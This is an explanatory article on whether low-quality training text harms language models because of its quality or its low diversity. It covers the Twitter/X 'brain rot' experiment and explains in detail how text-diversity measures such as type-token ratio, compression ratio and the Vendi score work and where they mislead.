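# Low Quality or Low Diversity? What Makes Some Training Text Degrade Language Models

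## The claim, and why quality and diversity are hard to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples, its training corpus. The choice of corpus affects what the model can do, and some studies conclude that low-quality text makes models worse. In these studies, researchers take a finished model, train one copy further on "junk" text and another on the same amount of control text, and give both copies the same tests. The junk copy scores worse, and the researchers attribute the gap to the low quality of the junk. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with posts from Twitter/X and reported losses in reasoning, long-context understanding and safety. Fortune covered the result under the headline *Just like humans, AI can get 'brain rot' from low-quality text* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

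But junk text usually differs from control text in several ways at once. It may be repetitive, cover only a few topics or come in very short pieces, and any of these might cause some or all of the damage.

### How models train, and how researchers measure damage

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, a developer runs the model over a very large corpus. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Continual pretraining* continues this training on new text, often to add a language or a specialist field. *Instruction tuning* is a later and much smaller round of training on requests paired with suitable answers, which turns a system that continues text into one that answers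 questions. Xing and colleagues instruction-tuned their models after continual pretraining, because a model that no longer follows instructions will fail a reasoning test whether or not it can still reason.

The *token budget* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Researchers usually match it between the junk and control conditions so that neither copy gets more training than the other. Conditions with the same budget can still differ in how many documents they contain. A million tokens is about 33,000 posts of 30 tokens each, or 10,000 posts of 100 tokens each. They can also differ in how much text is repeated, because the budget counts a token each time the model processes it. A thousand-token page shown a thousand times uses the same budget as a thousand different pages of the same length.

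To see what training did, researchers can run benchmarks (sets of questions with a score), or they can compute *held-out loss* on text that they kept out of training. For a text of $N$ tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

the average surprise at each correct token, in units called nats. Lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. If the loss on older kinds of text goes up after training on something new, researchers call the rise *forgetting*. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continual pretraining, tracks loss on both the new text and general text, but adds benchmarks too, since a change in loss need not show up as a change in what the model can do. A study that reports loss and a study that reports test scores may therefore disagree without either being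 wrong.

### Quality belongs to documents, diversity to sets

Wu's (2026) survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus definition of data quality. A workable definition is how good each document is by a stated standard. Any claim about quality has to state its standard, because the common standards measure quite different things.

Human raters can score documents for clarity or helpfulness, though increasingly another language model does this instead. If a document contains a checkable answer, accuracy can serve as the score, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the steps leading to it.

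At the scale of web crawls, engineers mostly rely on classifiers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe. The engineer picks a small reference set that counts as good, turns every document into a vector, and trains a simple classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary web documents. The classifier's output for a new document $x$ becomes its quality score, and only the top-scoring fraction of the crawl goes into training. With an ideal classifier that score would be

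$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

so a document scores well by being likely in the reference set and unlikely in the crawl. That may or may not amount to being good. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test: if a score tracks real quality, then training on clean text should beat training on dirty text even when the test text is dirty. They found this pattern in mixtures of clean and dirty documents that they put together themselves, and did not find it in the subsets that classifiers picked. They conclude that the classifier score lies closer to similarity of style or domain. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) points the same way: a classifier for "educational" value, on a scale from 0 to 5, gave higher marks to text after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia.

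Engagement is the loosest standard. Xing and colleagues used two definitions of junk, one of which was short posts with many likes, retweets, replies and quotes. These counts measure how readers responded to a post, so they are at best a proxy for anything in the text.

All these standards score one document at a time. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines the quality of a corpus as the average of these scores, $Q(D)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Q(x_i)$. This average doesn't account for copying, so replacing every document in a corpus with a copy of the best one raises $Q(D)$.

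*Data diversity* is how much the documents in a corpus differ from one another, so a single document can have a quality score but not a diversity score. *Lexical diversity* is variety of words and word sequences, *semantic diversity* is variety of meanings and topics, and *duplication* is the presence of exact, near or same-meaning copies. These can also vary independently. A thousand paraphrases of one news item differ in wording but hardly in meaning. A list of sentences of the form "the capital of X is Y" contains many facts but almost no vocabulary beyond the names. Wu adds that a corpus can cover many topics and still contain duplicates within each, and that a narrow corpus can have no duplicates.

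Quality and diversity can therefore vary independently, at least in principle:

| | High diversity | Low diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Accurate articles and well-written books on many subjects | One good textbook page, repeated ten thousand times |
| **Low quality** | Nonsense in which every document is different | One spam advertisement, repeated ten thousand times |

Real corpora do not spread evenly over the four cells. Spammers copy, so bad text from the web often lands in the bottom-right cell. Selecting for quality can instead make the better corpus less diverse. Wu lists this as a standing tension, since aggressive filtering removes rare topics along with the noise. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) examined a widely used quality filter and found that it probably favours text useful for reading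 comprehension over computer code. Quality and diversity may therefore be positively or negatively correlated, so researchers have to measure the correlation in each corpus.

### Confounder, mediator, or part of the label

Suppose a junk corpus is both lower in quality and more repetitive than its control, and the repetition causes the harm. Whether we can still attribute the harm to the text being junk depends on why the text is repetitive.

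A *confounder* varies with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the cause's. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age, which affects both Alzheimer's disease and death and so distorts any simple estimate of how much the disease shortens life. A *mediator* is a step between cause and outcome, as when social class affects diet and diet affects the heart.

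Low diversity could be either a confounder or a mediator. Suppose a researcher draws the junk text from a single spam campaign and the control text from a whole encyclopedia. Repetition is then a confounder, because it came from the sampling, and the researcher could have used equally bad but more varied text. If repetition accounts for the entire gap, the experiment gives no evidence that low quality itself does harm. Now suppose that people who write for clicks copy whatever formula worked last week. Repetition is then a mediator, because low-quality writing produces it and it damages the model. Diversity explains the harm in this case too, but a developer who adds the junk to the corpus still gets a worse model. Removing near-copies or drawing on more sources might be enough to fix this, without judging each document.

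The distinction also determines what a researcher should hold constant. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) advises adjusting for confounders but not mediators when estimating a total effect. In its example, people who met the recommended level of physical activity had lower blood levels of a diabetes marker, by 1.7 mmol/mol after adjustment for age, sex and education. Adjusting for obesity as well cut the difference to 1.5. That is the better estimate if obesity is a confounder, but it is too low if exercise works partly by reducing obesity, and the numbers alone don't show which is true. Similarly, if a junk study equalises duplication and finds a smaller gap, duplication could be a confounder or one of the ways junk text degrades the model.

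Still, people who build corpora can assemble the missing combinations of quality and diversity and train models on them, an option epidemiologists mostly lack. Training on junk as it occurs on the web shows the total effect of adding it, while training on junk at matched diversity shows the part of that effect that isn't due to a change in diversity.

In a third case, the quality label already includes diversity. For their second definition of junk, Xing and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model to sort posts, and the prompt listed spam-like repetitive phrases and extreme brevity among the marks of junk. Repetition within a post is a property of that post, but posts made of stock phrases also tend to resemble each other. *Beyond Scale* (2023) goes further and treats the variability of a corpus as one aspect of its quality. Under that definition, "low quality caused the decline" could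 be true whether the cause was bad sentences or repeated ones. Finding out which was responsible requires splitting the label into its parts and varying them separately.

### The rival accounts and what each predicts

There are five possible explanations for why a model trained on junk text does worse. In the table below, "harm" means the model scores lower than it would if trained on the same number of tokens of varied, good text.

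| Account | Varied nonsense | A good page repeated | What should remove the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | As harmful as repeated spam | Harmless | Better documents, even if equally repetitive |
| Diversity alone | Harmless | As harmful as repeated spam | More varied documents, even if equally bad |
| Both, with an interaction | Depends on how far variety offsets bad content | Depends on how far good content offsets repetition | Usually a change in both |
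| Text length | Harmful if the documents are short | Harmful if the page is short | Longer documents of the same kind |
| Distance from earlier training data | Harmful as far as it differs from that data | Harmful as far as it differs from that data | Continued exposure to the earlier kind of text |

The first account cannot be right at the extreme, because a model shown one page ten thousand times can learn only what is on that page. It is still unclear whether quality alone explains the harm at the levels of repetition found in real junk corpora.

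Experiments on artificial data, where the notion of a "bad" document hardly applies, support the diversity account. *Facts in Stats* (2025) built training sequences by placing facts in statistical templates, then tested the facts in templates where they had not appeared. Low diversity in training could severely damage recall of the facts, learning of the statistical pattern, or both, depending on how the contexts were structured. High diversity helped only with enough training, and an intermediate level did best when training was short. Junk experiments that train on few tokens might therefore understate the benefit of diversity.

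An interaction means that the effect of quality changes with the level of diversity; Schuler and colleagues would call diversity a *moderator*. Write $S$ for a model's score, with subscripts for good or junk text and varied or repeated text. The interaction is then the difference between two differences:

$$(S_{\text{good, varied}}-S_{\text{junk, varied}})-(S_{\text{good, repeated}}-S_{\text{junk, repeated}}).$$

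If junk does harm only when it is repetitive, the first bracket is near zero and the second is large. Comparing good varied text with repeated junk cannot show whether this is so, because it supplies only two of the four scores. The choice of test also matters. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality mainly helps on tests that resemble the training data, and diversity on tests that do not. The same pair of corpora could therefore favour the quality account on one benchmark and the diversity account on another.

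Length is an obvious possible cause of the degradation in the Twitter/X case, where the engagement-based junk consisted of posts under 30 tokens and the control of posts over 100. A 30-token document gives a model no practice at using information from hundreds of tokens back. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that models fine-tuned only on long examples matched or beat models fine-tuned on short ones, even on short tasks. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) found that longer worked solutions produced better reasoning at constant problem difficulty, with 300 training examples in each set. Both results come from fine-tuning on curated examples, which is quite different from continual pretraining on raw posts. *When Long Helps Short* also notes that earlier work on continual pretraining found the opposite, with long text hurting performance on short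 tasks.

On the distance account, even good text can degrade a model if it is far enough from the model's earlier training data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work in which a model trained on 300 billion tokens of English got worse at English after further training on German. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on educational web pages and then on mathematical text, which made it worse at predicting the web pages. They also tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and its average accuracy fell on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on general text, including text it had generated itself, removed almost all of that loss. But distance can explain a gap between junk and control only if the junk is further from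 the earlier data than the control is, and two sets of posts from the same platform may be about equally far away.

A corpus's distance from the earlier training data is also hard to separate from its diversity. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) measured what share of the tokens in old-domain test text occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For a 410-million-parameter model, the share was 34% when the new corpus was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657 nats. (The last figure means that the probability of the correct token roughly halved.) A corpus with a narrow vocabulary will tend to have a high share whatever its quality, because it leaves out so many tokens. Mixing in older text does not separate the two accounts either, since it makes the corpus both closer to the earlier data and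 more varied. Han and colleagues also reduced forgetting without changing the corpus. They changed one setting of the training algorithm, for the model's output layer only, which removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven cases where training stayed stable. If the same change shrank the gap between a junk-trained and a control-trained model, part of that gap would come from how training treats missing tokens, and cleaner text would not be the only way to reduce it.

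## How text diversity is measured, and where the measures mislead

Testing the diversity account requires a measure of how diverse each corpus is, and the dozens available respond to different things. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in ecology and economics and split diversity into three parts. *Variety* is the number of categories in a corpus, *balance* is how evenly the documents are spread over them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another. A corpus with fifty topics that is 98% about football has high variety but poor balance. The researchers tested 21 measures and found none that responded to only one part. A lower score may therefore mean fewer topics, one dominant topic, or more similar topics.

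### Counting words and phrases

The oldest and simplest measure is the *type-token ratio* (TTR), the number of distinct tokens $V$ divided by the total number $N$:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{V}{N}.$$

"The cat ate a fish" has a TTR of 1 because all five words are distinct. Ten copies of it score 5/50, or 0.1. A million words of varied prose with 50,000 distinct words score only 0.05, because common words recur in any long text and new words become steadily rarer. The problem is worse if $V$ counts a language model's own tokens, because a tokenizer with 100,000 entries caps $V$ at 100,000 however varied the text is. TTR can therefore only rank corpora with the same number of tokens. Averaging the ratio over single documents doesn't fix this, since a very short document has little room to repeat a word. The short junk posts in the Twitter/X experiment would tend to score higher than the longer control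 posts just because they are shorter.

The *moving-average* form (MATTR) computes the ratio inside a window of $w$ tokens, slides the window along the text one token at a time, and averages:

$$\text{MATTR}_w=\frac{1}{N-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1}\frac{V_{i,\,i+w-1}}{w},$$

where $V_{i,\,i+w-1}$ is the number of distinct tokens from position $i$ to position $i+w-1$. This makes long and short texts comparable, at a price. With a 500-word window, a 2,000-word page scores almost the same whether the corpus contains it once or ten thousand times, because no window is long enough to hold the same passage from two copies. MATTR picks up repetitive prose and misses duplication.

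An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. In the version used by Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the n-gram diversity score joins all the documents into one string $D$ and adds up the share of distinct n-grams at four lengths:

$$\text{NGD}(D)=\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams in } D}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in } D}.$$

The maximum score is 4. Ten copies of the cat sentence contain only five distinct n-grams at each length, so they score 5/50 + 5/49 + 5/48 + 5/47, or about 0.41. Some papers report only one of the four ratios, such as *Distinct-2* for pairs of words. N-gram measures can detect stock phrases made of common words, which TTR misses. But the score still falls with length, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out, because a longer text reuses a finite vocabulary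 even when its content stays varied.

*Self-repetition* looks for boilerplate across documents. For each 4-gram in a document, count the other documents that contain it, add up the counts, and take the logarithm:

$$\text{SRS}(d)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}N_i\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of 4-grams in document $d$ and $N_i$ is the count for the $i$-th. The corpus score is the average over documents. A long document has more 4-grams and so more chances to match, which again ties the score to length.

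*Self-BLEU* compares whole texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a platform for testing text generators, turned it on a generator's own output, with each text $s$ in the set $S$ scored against the others:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\;S\setminus\{s\}).$$

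A lower Self-BLEU score means more diverse text. The score depends heavily on the n-gram length $n$, so it is hard to interpret unless $n$ is reported. For one generator in *Texygen*, it was 0.916 with pairs of words and 0.408 with runs of up to five. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found the score weak at detecting mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. For training corpora, the main obstacle is running time, which grows with the square of the number of texts. This makes the score intractable for large collections, according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021). Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar scores would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions, a tiny collection compared with a pretraining corpus.

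### Compression

A compressor shortens a file by exploiting repetition, so the amount it saves can serve as a measure of redundancy. The compression ratio is

$$\text{CR}(D)=\frac{\text{size of } D}{\text{compressed size of } D},$$

and a higher value means more redundancy and less diversity. Most papers use gzip, which stores data in a format called DEFLATE. As Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, describes it, the format saves space in two ways. It replaces a string that has occurred before with a pointer, in effect "go back 20 characters and copy 180", and it gives frequent symbols shorter codes.

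The cat sentence is small enough to compress by hand. With a full stop and a space it takes 20 characters, so ten copies take 200 bytes. Under DEFLATE's fixed code table the first copy costs 8 bits per character, or 160 bits. One pointer covers the remaining 180 characters, with 13 bits for the length and 8 for the distance. Markers for the start and end of the block add 10 bits. The total is 191 bits, which rounds up to 24 bytes, and the compression ratio is 200/24, or about 8.3. (A gzip file also has 18 bytes of header and checksum, which matter for a single tweet but not for a corpus.)

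DEFLATE also saves space when sentences match only in part. If the second sentence is "The dog ate a fish", DEFLATE stores a pointer for "The ", three letters for "dog" and a pointer for the rest. This takes 55 bits, compared with 160 for a sentence with nothing to copy. Text written to a template therefore compresses well even if every document is different.

Random characters, by contrast, have a low compression ratio. If someone types the 26 letters and the space at random with equal probability, no code can average fewer than $\log_2 27\approx 4.75$ bits per character, so the ratio for a long file stored at 8 bits per character cannot get much above 8/4.75, or about 1.7. Deutsch gives a ratio of 2.5 to 3 for ordinary English, so judged by compression alone, the random text is far more diverse.

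Compression ratios also don't distinguish copying from regularity of style, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a corpus contains duplicates. In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) traced the origin of every token in 2.51 billion tokens of model output about 167,034 patients. One part of the output, a single summary per patient, contained almost no duplicated text but still shrank by 81% when compressed, because the summaries shared phrasing and structure.

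Researchers can use the same compressor to measure grammatical repetition by replacing each word with its part of speech and compressing the sequence of tags. "The cat ate a fish" and "The judge read a letter" both become determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, so the ratio on tags (CR:POS) rises when sentences follow a few patterns, even if their words differ. Shaib and colleagues used a set of 36 tags. With so few symbols, the ratios are much higher than on words. For news text they were 5.3 to 5.9 on tags and 2.3 to 2.7 on words, and the two scales aren't comparable. CR:POS doesn't measure content, and tagging is slow. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), which measured the diversity of pretraining data, left it out because it required too much computation.

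Papers also disagree about whether to divide the original size by the compressed size or the reverse. The formula in Shaib and colleagues divides original by compressed, although their prose describes the inverse. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites them for the measure but divides compressed by original, as do *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) and Lazem and Teahan. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) defines the ratio as original over compressed, then reports its reciprocal as "diversity", which is 37.79% for English Wikipedia, equivalent to a ratio of 2.6. The same text can therefore score 2.5 in one paper, where higher means less diverse, and 0.4 in another, where higher means more diverse. A value above 1 almost always means original over compressed, since text rarely grows under compression.

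### Distant copies and document order

A DEFLATE pointer can reach back at most 32,768 bytes, roughly 5,000 to 6,000 words of English. If the nearest earlier copy of a passage is further back than that, gzip stores the passage again as if it were new.

Suppose a corpus contains ten copies each of 40 unrelated 5,000-byte pages, 2 million bytes in all, and each page on its own compresses by a factor of 2.5, to 2,000 bytes. If the copies of each page are next to each other, the previous copy is always within gzip's search window, so each copy after the first takes only about 60 bytes of pointers. The file compresses to about 100,000 bytes, a ratio of about 20. If the 40 pages instead appear in turn and the whole series repeats ten times, the nearest copy of each page is 200,000 bytes back, outside the window. Gzip then finds none of the copies, and the ratio is 2.5. Both files contain the same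 documents the same number of times, but the second has a compression ratio like that of ordinary English.

*Less is More* (2022), which used gzip to classify texts, ran into the same limit. In a Chinese news collection with about 11 KB per sample, the window held only about three samples, and joining many samples before compressing gave poor accuracy. Document order doesn't always matter, though. When Lazem and Teahan shuffled their records, the ratio changed by at most 0.0003. Their pipeline had pasted each patient's notes into that patient's output 42.8 times on average, and shuffling whole records probably keeps most of those copies together.

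A compressor with a longer window reduces the problem. On the clinical corpus, gzip reached a ratio of about 17, while LZMA, which can refer much further back, reached about 32. Zstandard, another common compressor, has a long-distance option with a default window of $2^{27}$ bytes (about 134 million), according to Debian's manual page. Even that is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a practical approach is to draw a sample of fixed size from each corpus, shuffle the documents, compress with a window larger than the sample, and repeat with several random draws. The size is fixed because a larger sample gives the compressor more earlier text to copy from.

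Sampling a corpus can hide most of its duplicates. If every document has one duplicate in the corpus and the sample takes 1% of the documents, only about 1% of the sampled documents will have their duplicate in the sample. A corpus in which half the documents are redundant would then seem to have almost no duplicates. Duplicates have to be counted over the full corpus by a separate method, such as hashing each document and looking for matches.

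### Length confounds the scores

Shaib and colleagues studied how much these scores overlap. They sampled 500 inputs from two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and collected summaries by six language models. They scored the summaries alongside three human texts: the full article, its first three sentences, and a reference summary. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other n-gram scores, so reporting TTR or n-gram diversity alongside it adds little information. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the rest, and Self-BLEU weakly. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting compression ratios on words and on part-of-speech tags, self-repetition, and Self-BLEU, always with the length of the texts. They found an average similarity based on BERTScore, which compares texts by word embeddings, less useful because it barely varied between sources.

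Length has to be on that list because it can produce most of a difference in diversity by itself. These are some of their compression ratios for CNN/Daily Mail:

| Text | Average length (words) | Ratio at full length | Ratio after cutting to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 |
| Reference summaries | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 |
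| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.543 | 2.960 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 |

At full length, the articles score as less diverse than their own first three sentences. The writers and subjects are the same, so neither can explain the gap. A long article repeats the same names and terms, probably close enough together for gzip to replace the repeats. After truncation the two scores nearly coincide, because both texts then consist of much the same opening words. The reference summaries are a better test. The gap between their score and the articles' score shrinks from 0.338 to 0.079 after truncation, so length accounted for about three-quarters of it. Length accounted for the whole gap in self-repetition, where the articles scored 6.216 and the summaries 3.842 at full length, and both scored 2.763 after truncation.

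Controlling for length can also change how sources rank. StableLM's summaries were the least diverse at full length, but Llama-2's were after the cut. Rankings also changed when Shaib and colleagues scored five sets of training instructions. Dolly had the lowest ratio at full length (2.578, against 2.886 for Open Assistant). After they equalised the number and length of the instructions, Open Assistant had the lowest (2.370, against 2.832 for Dolly). A lower ratio means more diverse text, so someone choosing by the raw scores would have picked the less diverse of the two sets.

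Matching the token budget is therefore not enough in a junk experiment. If the control posts are longer than the junk posts, only they have room to dwell on one subject. The control corpus may then look less diverse than the junk for a reason unrelated to how much the documents differ from one another. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) controls for length by ranking each text only against others of the same length, in ten bands from least to most diverse. It also reports the opposite bias in a semantic score for stories, which tends to favour longer ones. Comparing two corpora within a length requires texts of that length in both, but in the engagement version of the Twitter/X experiment the lengths of junk and control posts did not overlap. The remaining option is to truncate the longer posts, which hides any repetition in the part removed.

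### One opinion in a thousand phrasings

Lexical scores, including compression ratio, cannot distinguish a thousand different opinions from one opinion worded a thousand ways, because they are computed from the characters or words on the page. For example, "The minister should resign", "It is time for her to step down" and "She cannot stay in office after this" express the same opinion but share almost no words. A corpus of a thousand such sentences has a high TTR, a low Self-BLEU and an unremarkable compression ratio. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compared scores based on wording with scores based on content and found low agreement between them.

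Measures of semantic diversity start from *embeddings*. A separate model turns each document $i$ into a vector $e_i$, trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. The most common summary of these distances is their average over all pairs,

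$$\text{MPD}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

An average of this kind hardly changes once a corpus is moderately varied. If a large corpus covers $m$ equally common topics, and documents on the same topic are identical while documents on different topics are unrelated, the average distance is about $1-1/m$, which is 0.90 for ten topics and 0.99 for a hundred. Copying every document ten times also barely changes the average, because each distance between two different documents is repeated the same number of times.

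Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built series of five sets, each with 10,000 items, in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the five sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average rank correlation with the true order dropped to about half. Graph Entropy, which computes an entropy from a graph built over the embeddings, performed best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88.

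Nearest-neighbour measures ask instead whether each document has a close twin. The Chamfer distance averages the distance from each document to its closest neighbour:

$$\text{Chamfer}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

Su and colleagues recommend this measure for variety, but it is too sensitive to copies for some purposes. Adding one copy of every document brings it to zero, even if the corpus covers a wide range of subjects, and further copies have no effect. It also falls as a corpus grows, because documents in a larger corpus tend to have closer neighbours.

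Kalyan and colleagues counted the texts that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Their corpus was synthetic text written for children up to age ten, in five stages of difficulty. At every stage, story and dialogue passages looked more diverse by compression than instruction-response pairs did, scoring 34% to 36% on the reciprocal scale against 31% to 33%. But the passages looked less diverse by the neighbour count, also at every stage, because 5% to 15% of them had a neighbour that close, against 2% to 4% of the pairs. A paper that reported only one measure could therefore have found either kind of text more diverse, depending on which measure it used.

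The *Vendi score* estimates how many completely different documents a set is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where researchers convert the entropy of a population's species into an effective number of species. Fill an $n\times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of documents, with 1 on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are non-negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is

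$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 4 for four unrelated documents, 1 for four identical ones, and 1.75 for three copies of one document plus one unrelated document, where the non-zero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. In the example with $m$ topics, the score is $m$, so increasing the number of topics from 10 to 100 raises the score from 10 to 100, while the average distance rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

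The score has limits too. Copying every document ten times leaves it unchanged, so it has to be compared with the number of documents, $n$. Computing it from a full similarity matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$. Friedman and Dieng give a faster method that works directly from $d$-dimensional embeddings and takes time proportional to $d^2n$, but then at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero, so the score cannot exceed $d$. With a popular 384-dimensional embedding model, a million unrelated documents could score at most 384.

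All these measures depend on the embedding model used. When Su and colleagues switched to embeddings trained to capture writing style, the measures could no longer track topics. The choice mattered even among models meant to capture meaning. Mean pairwise distance performed weakly on two of the three components with one such model and reasonably with another. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences, so their rankings may not hold for whole documents.

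The size of a difference in diversity also depends on the measure, so a percentage drop on one measure can't be assumed to hold on another. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave the open model OLMo short openings from its own training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. When the model always chose the most probable token, Distinct-2 fell from 0.709 to 0.276, a drop of 61%. A version of the Vendi score that discounts the variety already present in the openings fell from 339 to 219, a drop of 35%.

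### Noise can look like diversity

Gibberish scored as diverse on compression measures, and real junk text has some of the same advantage because misspellings, usernames, web links and broken sentences add new strings without adding meanings. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) notes that scores based on counting unique tokens may respond to random word swaps. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* found that, on average, every measure it tested rated low-quality sets of generated sentences as more diverse than high-quality ones. On low-quality text, the accuracy of measures based on wording fell below 40%, while those based on content remained reliable.

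This error favours the quality account in the dispute over junk text. When a junk corpus and its control get equal lexical scores, the junk may still contain far fewer distinct things to learn, because noise may have raised its score. Damage caused by low diversity could then be wrongly attributed to low quality. Removing links and usernames before scoring would take out the most obvious noise. A semantic measure would also help, but only partly, since even the content-based scores rated poor text as more diverse.

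### The smallest useful report

The set that Shaib and colleagues recommend suits a few hundred model outputs. For a training corpus, Self-BLEU is too slow, and a count of duplicates does much of the work of self-repetition. Anyone who claims that two corpora differ in diversity, or that they don't, should report at least these four things:

1. The number of documents and tokens in each corpus, and the distribution of document lengths. Without these, nobody can interpret the other scores.
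2. The compression ratio, with its direction stated, on shuffled samples of equal size in bytes, from documents cut to equal length. The compressor's window should be larger than the sample, and the report should give the spread over several draws.
3. The share of documents with an exact or near copy elsewhere, counted over the whole corpus.
4. The Vendi score for equal numbers of documents of equal length, along with the share that have a neighbour above a stated cosine. Both need the name of the embedding model.

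## The Twitter/X "brain rot" experiment and its checks on diversity

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline supposedly caused by too much trivial online content. Xing and colleagues tested whether such content also degrades language models. They checked the diversity of their corpora with a type-token ratio and a count of exact duplicates. On both measures, the short and popular posts that did the most harm were more varied than the control posts. Repetition therefore doesn't explain the harm here. Low diversity of another kind still could, because the two checks don't cover topics, authors or meaning.

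### Two definitions of junk

The posts come from a public collection of tweets from 2021 to 2023. The researchers kept English posts, counted tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, and selected junk and control posts in two separate ways.

The first, called M1, is based on engagement. It measures a post's popularity as the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. A junk post has fewer than 30 tokens (the median length in the collection) and a popularity above 500 (the top 3%). A control post has more than 100 tokens (the top 1% by length) and a popularity of zero. M1 therefore compares short, popular posts with long posts that got no engagement, so length and popularity change together.

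The second, M2, classifies posts by content, using GPT-4o-mini to label each one junk or high-quality. In the version that Xing and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026, human annotators agreed with 107 of 141 labels (76%). Random labelling at the same overall rates would give about 53% agreement, so the labels are informative but noisy.

Long posts that nobody liked are rare. The collection yielded only 1.22 million tokens of them, so the researchers cut every other corpus to the same size. They also mixed junk and control text to make corpora with 80%, 50% and 20% junk.

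The researchers started from four models that were already instruction-tuned: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (the last number is the parameter count in billions). They trained each copy on its corpus for three epochs, or complete passes, for a total of about 3.7 million tokens. They then tuned every copy, along with the baseline Llama, on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and answers.

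Of the tests, ARC-Challenge and RULER matter most for the diversity question. The ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172 multiple-choice questions on grade-school science. The researchers ran it with and without *chain of thought*, where the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers. RULER consists of 13 synthetic tasks on texts of 4,096 tokens, such as finding planted values among distractors. The researchers also ran tests of safety and personality.

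### How far the scores fell

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with ARC-Challenge under chain of thought:

| Share of junk | M1: ARC-Challenge | M1: RULER | M2: ARC-Challenge | M2: RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
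| Baseline | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

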